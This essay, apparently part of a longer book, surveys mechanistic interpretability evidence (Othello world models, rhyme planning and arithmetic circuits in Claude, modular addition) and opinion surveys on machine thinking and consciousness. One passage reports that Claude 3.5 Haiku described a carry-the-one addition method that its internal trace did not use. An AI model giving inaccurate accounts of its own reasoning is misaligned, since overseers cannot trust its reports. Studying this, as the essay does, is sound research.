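If Block is right that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its replies, behavioural tests can measure it only indirectly. Researchers can record every number in a language model as it runs, change some of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a person. The field that studies models this way is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

### Reading, editing and tracing

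Van Duijn and colleagues use a test that psychologists give to children to explain what the methods add. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is away. The children are asked where he will look for it. A model might answer "blue" because it keeps track of what Maxi believes, or because the story and its answer were in its training text.

A network turns each token into a list of numbers, its *activations*, and recalculates the list at every layer. In *probing*, researchers collect activations from many texts, label each text by whether some property holds, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. A *linear probe* multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If the total is above zero, the probe predicts that the property holds. In Maxi's case, a probe would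 have to recover where he thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is.

A successful probe can mislead, because a powerful one may work out the property itself instead of finding it in the network, and because a network may contain information that it never uses. Researchers therefore also *intervene*. They change the activations to encode Maxi's belief as "green" and check whether the model then answers "green". In *circuit tracing*, they follow the main steps from the question to the answer.

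### A network that never saw the board

In the board game Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip several discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds each square.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Its first choice of next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. To check whether it had memorised games, they trained another copy without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games. That copy's first choice was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

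The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network, so their accuracy depended largely on what the network had learned in training. Next the researchers altered the activations until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that were legal on the altered board, which shows that it used the information.

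These results needed a nonlinear probe. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, so it was unclear whether the network stored the board in any simple form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes can read this property, but researchers had been looking for a different one.

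A little algebra explains the earlier failure. Let *s* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let *p* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *s* and *p* are equal. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum, *us* + *vp* + *b*, which would have to be positive when *s* and *p* are equal and negative when they differ. The two sums for equal values add up to 2*b*, and so do the two for different values. No choice of weights works, because 2*b* would have to be both positive and negative.

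The finding holds for other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

This result depends on the training data. Li and colleagues also trained a network on a much smaller set of championship games, and its first choice was illegal about 5% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes later tests by Vafa and colleagues of a network trained on championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal moves, most of the games it went on to produce were invalid. Experts' habits probably help a network predict their next move without any knowledge of the board, a shortcut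 that random games don't offer.

Even the network trained on random games gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues found that the total rises during the game to 7.1% at move 58. Measuring this total is a stricter test than checking only whether the network's first choice is legal.

The Othello work is good evidence that a system can build a usable model of a situation from sequences of symbols alone. But an Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and every move list describes it completely, whereas ordinary text describes the world only partly and often wrongly.

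### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for similar evidence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model the company had released in October 2024. They built a substitute for parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, units that each tend to be active for one recognisable idea. They then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the next word.

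When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. There was also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme that made sense. The "rabbit" features also helped produce "like", which leads to a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit"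 features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time.

So a model that writes one word at a time can select a later word in advance and write towards it. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their examples as successes that do not form a representative sample.

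Outsiders can't inspect Claude, so they have tried the experiment on open models. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the end of lines that rhyme with one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at the end of a new line. Given a line ending in "wing", one model wrote a second line ending in "sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. They concluded that implicit planning is universal and starts at about one billion parameters.

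Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard for planning, in which something inside the model must both cause a later word and shape the words before it to suit that word. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the word "an" is right only if "accountant" comes next. The smallest Qwen-3 model they tested always wrote "a". The one with 14 billion parameters usually got "an" right, but did so less reliably when they switched off its "accountant" features. In couplets, they could change the final rhyme of the larger models by altering features at the end of the first line, but the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words had.

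There is even less evidence of planning in the smallest models. Early in 2026, Jacopin reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the Claude result had replicated on two small models, but corrected this in July because the intervention had worked only just before the rhyming word, not at the line break. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) then replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin calls this a limit on the Claude finding, not a refutation, since these models are hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the available tools are coarser.

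Some of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues got consistent effects at the last word of the first line, where a model must represent the sound anyway because it has just read the word. Hanna and Ameisen found that their larger models look back at that word when the second line is nearly finished, so changing the sound represented there would change the rhyme even if the model had planned nothing. Looking back can't explain one other result from Maar and colleagues. When they showed each model its own second line without the first line or the final word, it supplied a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. The earlier words in the line therefore favoured the rhyme, but the evidence that a model had picked a particular word in advance still comes mainly from research on Claude by the company that makes it.

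### Adding one way and explaining another

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the answer at about 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the answer ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the method taught in schools, but the trace showed no sign of it. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to add and, separately, learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

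People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair furthest to the right most often, but they explained their choices by quality, and almost none accepted that position had mattered. A false explanation is therefore compatible with intelligence. But an interrogator learns little by asking a machine how it reached an answer, as Turing's examiner does when he asks the machine to defend a line of its sonnet. The machine's defence can show that it can give good reasons, but not that those reasons produced the line.

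In the model's favour, the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. For example, it is active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had learned a form of addition general enough to use wherever it helps to predict the next word.

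### Three levels of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts connect. They distinguish three levels of understanding, each with its own kind of evidence from inside the model.

In *conceptual* understanding, a model links the many ways one thing can appear. One example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge.

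A model with *state-of-the-world* understanding connects such concepts into facts and keeps them up to date, as the Othello network does when it tracks the board. A model with *principled* understanding replaces separate facts with the rule that generates them.

The best example of the third level is a tiny network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network first memorised the sums in its training set and got most others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, it began to get nearly all the others right.

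Inside, the researchers found that it had come to treat each number as a rotation around a circle. To add *a* and *b*, it combines the two rotations and gives each possible answer *c* a score, which is a sum of terms of the form

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

for several values of *k*, the number of times the numbers wind around the circle. The right answer scores 1 every time. A single value of *k* isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well, but different values of *k* favour different wrong answers. Two values illustrate this for 55 + 71, though the network used five.

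| Possible answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 35 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.37 | 0.63 |
| 55 | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.31 |

This case matters for Block's argument because a look-up table of all 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums would have been easy to store, and the network did begin with something like a table. After the change, it gave the same answers to the sums it had trained on but produced them in a different way. Nanda and colleagues switched off parts of the network at different stages and saw the general method forming while the memorised answers still dominated.

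### Many rules of thumb

Critics of this picture think that models mostly run on large collections of shallow tricks, and the Othello research also gives their view some support. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues studied how the network works out its board and described its method as a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons update particular squares only when a player takes A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Others track how far the game has gone and favour squares on the edge, because late moves often land there. The network does have a model of the board, but it seems to maintain it with many local rules rather than one general rule for flipping discs.

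Beckmann and Queloz accept much of this. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages to general methods, that run side by side with little central control. A poor method can override a good one. Researchers have found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of an argument. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" than one about apples being fruit, because other parts of the model respond to how plausible the statements sound. This may explain some of the failures on reworded problems.

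Memory and logical reasoning are partly separable in language models. When Merullo and colleagues removed weights that matter for only a few inputs, their models became worse at reciting passages and answering questions from memory, but kept most of their ability to reason logically.

Using heuristics doesn't by itself disqualify a model, since people use them constantly, and the two rough paths for 36 + 59 do give the right sum. Beckmann and Queloz think the important difference is that people can notice when a shortcut has failed and look for a simpler principle that covers all the cases. They find little sign of this ability in language models. Without it, they argue, we can't tell from a long run of correct answers whether a model has grasped a principle or has enough tricks to cover the questions so far.

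In July 2026 Anthropic described a small part of Claude's internal activity, the "J-space", whose contents the model can use for many purposes. For example, when "France" is active there, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-space with the small part of brain activity that people can put into words and reason with deliberately. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". A judge might not have noticed the difference from small talk, but probably would have by setting hard problems. Only Anthropic can run this experiment on Claude, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that such findings are hard for others to replicate.

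### What this evidence can settle

The internal evidence against the look-up-table argument is strong. Shieber's calculation had already shown that no real machine could store a reply to every conversation, but it left open what a machine does instead. The experiments on Othello, Dallas and modular addition give part of the answer by showing that models build intermediate results, use them for more than one purpose and change their answers predictably when someone edits those results. Block thought his machine lacked general methods for solving problems, whereas the modular addition network has one. However, researchers have traced at most a small fraction of what a large model does, so a finding about one task is weak evidence about the next.

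None of this answers Searle. A man who ran Claude by hand would see the "rabbit" feature as one more number, and he could not tell from the arithmetic that it had to do with rabbits. Searle also held that we should stop crediting a machine with understanding once a formal program accounts for its behaviour. Tracing supplies such an account, so by his standard each success weakens the case for understanding. Beckmann and Queloz count the same results as evidence of understanding because they take understanding to mean making the right connections. The two sides could agree on every activation in the model and still disagree about what understanding is.

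## What researchers and the public say about thinking machines

Shortly after his forecast about five-minute games, Turing predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves connects this prediction with Turing's choice of ordinary people as interrogators. A machine that passed with them would mark a change in how the public saw machines, which experts might be too close to the subject to notice.

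Turing's condition is hard to meet, because a speaker can expect contradiction even when few people disagree. If 90% of people accept a claim, the chance that at least one of five random listeners does not accept it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For his forecast to come true, nearly everyone would have to agree, and in 2000 philosophers were still arguing about the Chinese Room.

The part about words has largely come true. AI companies call the text a model writes before its answer "thinking". YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* asked whether AI was better or worse at thinking than various public figures. Republicans were more likely to answer "better" than "worse" for every figure except Elon Musk, and Democrats were for all but three. Some respondents may only have meant that AI gives better answers. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% rated AI above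 humans and 18% rated it below.

Rapaport (2026) argues that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent. By that standard, much of what Turing predicted was a change in how people talk. People who say a machine thinks may still disagree about whether it understands language, has general intelligence or is conscious, and surveys have covered these questions separately.

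### Understanding language

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The main results cover 327 people who had published at least two papers in the field's leading venues in the previous three years. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, at least weakly, that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learned from sources such as images.

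The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the word as they thought the field should. Two people with the same opinion of a model could therefore give opposite answers if one thought understanding required contact with the world and the other didn't.

The sample also leaned towards agreement because it overrepresented Americans. They made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 61% of American respondents agreed, compared with 31% of Europeans. If the extra 23% of respondents had answered as the Europeans did, overall agreement would have fallen by about 0.23 × 30 ≈ 7 points, to 44%.

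Only 36% thought that text-only benchmarks could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. So at least 15% must have believed that a model could learn to understand language from text but that such benchmarks couldn't measure that understanding. The Turing test also uses only text, but unlike a benchmark, it lets a judge follow up on a suspicious answer.

### General intelligence

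In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), which included a survey of researchers. In it, 76% answered that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. According to The Decoder, 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia and 53% from North America. They chose which themes to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with a physical body. The 76% is therefore a share of only those who chose to answer questions about general intelligence, and they may differ from the rest.

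The question also called for a forecast about one method, so a researcher could consider scaling insufficient and still believe that current models think, or expect general intelligence to arrive soon by another route. Respondents answered before the proofs and physics results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

Public debate can give a poor idea of what researchers believe. In the 2022 survey, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP. The actual figure was 17%.

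### Consciousness

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and has feelings such as pleasure or pain. Some respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by a given year. The table shows the median answers.

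| Year | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| 2100 | 70% | 60% |

The averages for 2024 were higher, at 12% and 16%, because a minority gave large probabilities. The median respondent in both groups thought there was a 60% chance that people would be able to tell if an AI system had experience.

The University of Waterloo reported that two-thirds of 300 Americans surveyed by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, in a study published in 2024, thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the figures above, because the two-thirds includes people who credit ChatGPT with only a trace of consciousness, and they might have given Dreksler and colleagues a probability of 5%. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* adds that non-experts don't understand phenomenal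 consciousness, meaning what an experience feels like from the inside, in the same way as neuroscientists or psychologists do.

Colombatto and Fleming found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using ChatGPT may lead people to see it as conscious, or people who already see it that way may use it more. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at identifying GPT-5's writing. So it seems possible to be good at recognising a machine and still believe that it has experiences, much as Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk privately with a program she had watched him build.

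*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a public increasingly ready to see AI as conscious. It cites Anthis and colleagues, who found that about 20% of US adults thought sentient AI and human-level AI already existed. But the surveys used different questions, so comparing their results can't show whether the belief is spreading.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish the public's beliefs about AI's experiences from its beliefs about AI's intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan. The two are not entirely separate, though, because most of the public in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or judge, or to write complex books. The AI researchers did not reach a majority saying this about any task on the list. If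 a machine writes an excellent complex novel, people who hold the public's view will have to credit it with experience or decide that writing such novels doesn't require it.

### The AI effect

Deciding that novels never required experience would be close to the AI effect, the tendency to discount a task once a machine can do it. This tendency may lead people to see too little in a machine, and Gonçalves calls it the counterpart of the ELIZA effect, which leads them to see too much.

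Chess is the standard example of people changing what counts as intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov, he told *The New York Times*, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) cites Hofstadter for the broader claim that people keep redefining "real intelligence" to preserve what sets humans apart. But his own change of mind was reasonable, since Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible moves.

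Some people have since discounted conversation as a sign of thought, as happened earlier with chess. In 1949 Jefferson treated language as the mark of human thought. In 2025 Sarah Dillon, a professor of English at Cambridge, said that language models made the Turing test irrelevant because they are "just sequence prediction machines". Her reason is weaker than Hofstadter's was for discounting chess. Developers train the models to predict, but that leaves open how the models do it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme before writing the line that led to it. Later language models also write proofs and solve physics problems, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess.

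### Why the pass caused so little stir

Scientific American's article says GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 "barely made the news" because people raise the standard whenever AI meets it. Another explanation is that researchers had rejected the test long before any machine passed.

The dates support this for many researchers. Hayes and Ford attacked the test in 1995. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), French asked whether anyone really needed computers that make spelling mistakes to fool people. He proposed accepting the computer as a valid conversation partner and using it as a sophisticated source of information. Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring On the Turing Decathlon* describes a workshop in Austin, held after Eugene Goostman's supposed pass, where about 50 researchers agreed unanimously that measuring diverse kinds of intelligence would take diverse tests. In *Twenty Years Beyond the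 Turing Test* (2020), José Hernández-Orallo wrote that developments in AI had left the test "further behind".

Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that virtually every AI textbook presents the test as an important topic, yet reports of programs passing it had had little effect. A journal accepted the paper three months before Jones and Bergen released their GPT-4.5 result, so the researchers it describes can't have moved the standard in response to that result.

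But the lack of headlines probably had more to do with people's familiarity with chatbots than with any rejection of the test. Newspapers had widely covered Goostman's much weaker result in 2014. By 2025, hundreds of millions of people had talked with chatbots, so a controlled experiment may have seemed to confirm something they already knew.

The accusation of moving the standard is fairest against people who used to cite machines' poor conversation as evidence that machines couldn't think. If failing a test lowers the probability that a machine thinks, passing it must raise that probability, though perhaps only slightly, so these people can't consistently give the pass no weight.

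Proposed replacements have run into the same problem. After language models mastered the first Winograd schemas, Levesque's alternative to the test, researchers had to write a harder set. Gary Marcus recalled in Scientific American that soon after Goostman's result he proposed testing whether a program could watch any television programme or online video and answer questions about it, such as why Russia invaded Crimea. Some current models accept video and answer questions about it, so researchers can now try his test on them.

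### The 75th anniversary

On 2 October 2025, the Royal Society in London held a meeting to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. The Society promised "a diversity of voices" in its announcement, *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025). According to the University of Southampton's *Web Science Institute celebrates 75 years of the Turing Test* (2025), more than 175 people attended and over 1,000 followed online.

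Ball reported in *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?* that the speakers were fairly unanimous in judging that the test was meaningless and always had been. The organisers had invited the speakers, including prominent critics of the test such as Marcus, so their agreement is weak evidence of opinion in the field as a whole.

*Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, gives their reasons. Wendy Hall, the computer scientist who opened the meeting, said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings" because people are so easy to fool. The computer scientist Alan Kay supported this with the story of ELIZA. He also suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that Turing's should be fairly short. Marcus said language models arguably pass the test, and that this is one reason society is betting so much money that general intelligence is close.

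The argument from ELIZA is mistaken because Weizenbaum's users were not trying to find out whether they were talking to a machine. Jones and Bergen's judges were, and they usually recognised ELIZA. ELIZA shows that people readily respond to a program as if it had a mind, not that any program can pass. Dillon made the better objection that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

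In November, Gonçalves answered critics of the Turing test, some of whom say it has harmed society by making imitation the goal of AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has warned of a "Turing trap", in which machines that can replace workers weaken workers' bargaining power. Gonçalves replies that knitting frames were already imitating craftsmen's work in the nineteenth century, long before Turing proposed the test in 1950. He would rather question an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation than blame the test.

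### What to measure instead

On 15 and 16 October 2025, researchers met at King's College, Cambridge, where Turing had studied, for the King's E-Lab conference *The Next Turing Tests*. Google's James Manyika posed the opening question, "We've passed the Turing test, now what?" (Forward, 2025, *Imitation and Intelligence*). The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejected the idea of a single general intelligence. She said current AI is good at reaching a set goal but lacks the curiosity and play through which children learn about causes.

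Villegas Moreno, Calcagno and Broestl, in *From Imitation to Insight*, list what participants proposed to measure:

- how a system reaches its answers, judging by response times and patterns of error;
- how efficiently it explores and learns in an unfamiliar environment with limited resources;
- whether it can work out causes and predict what would happen if something changed;
- how it affects people's well-being, independence and safety;
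- how much energy it uses for what it can do.

Response times and errors could help to show whether a system reasoned or remembered, which is the kind of difference Block cared about. One suggested sign is the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the colour of a printed word if the word spells a different colour. But a machine could be intelligent without showing the effect, and developers could train one to imitate it. Forward reports that a company already uses the Stroop effect to identify people online, which again tests whether something seems human.

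A system's energy use and effects on people are good to know, but they don't show whether it is intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and others published another proposal for evaluating AI in *Science* in August 2026. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI (CHIA), they would ask whether a system's strengths suit its role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits society overall. These questions don't test for intelligence either, since a pocket calculator might do well on all three.

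On consciousness, the Cambridge participants thought tests "can shift beliefs but not settle metaphysics". They also recommended tracking how public language adapts as systems change, which would provide the evidence needed to check Turing's forecast about how people would use words.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng stays closer to Turing's design in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge sets work to be done on a computer over several days, and a machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. The machine gains nothing by hiding what it is, and the judge assesses its finished work instead of the impression it makes. Epoch AI's staff held models to a similar standard in November 2026, and none met it.
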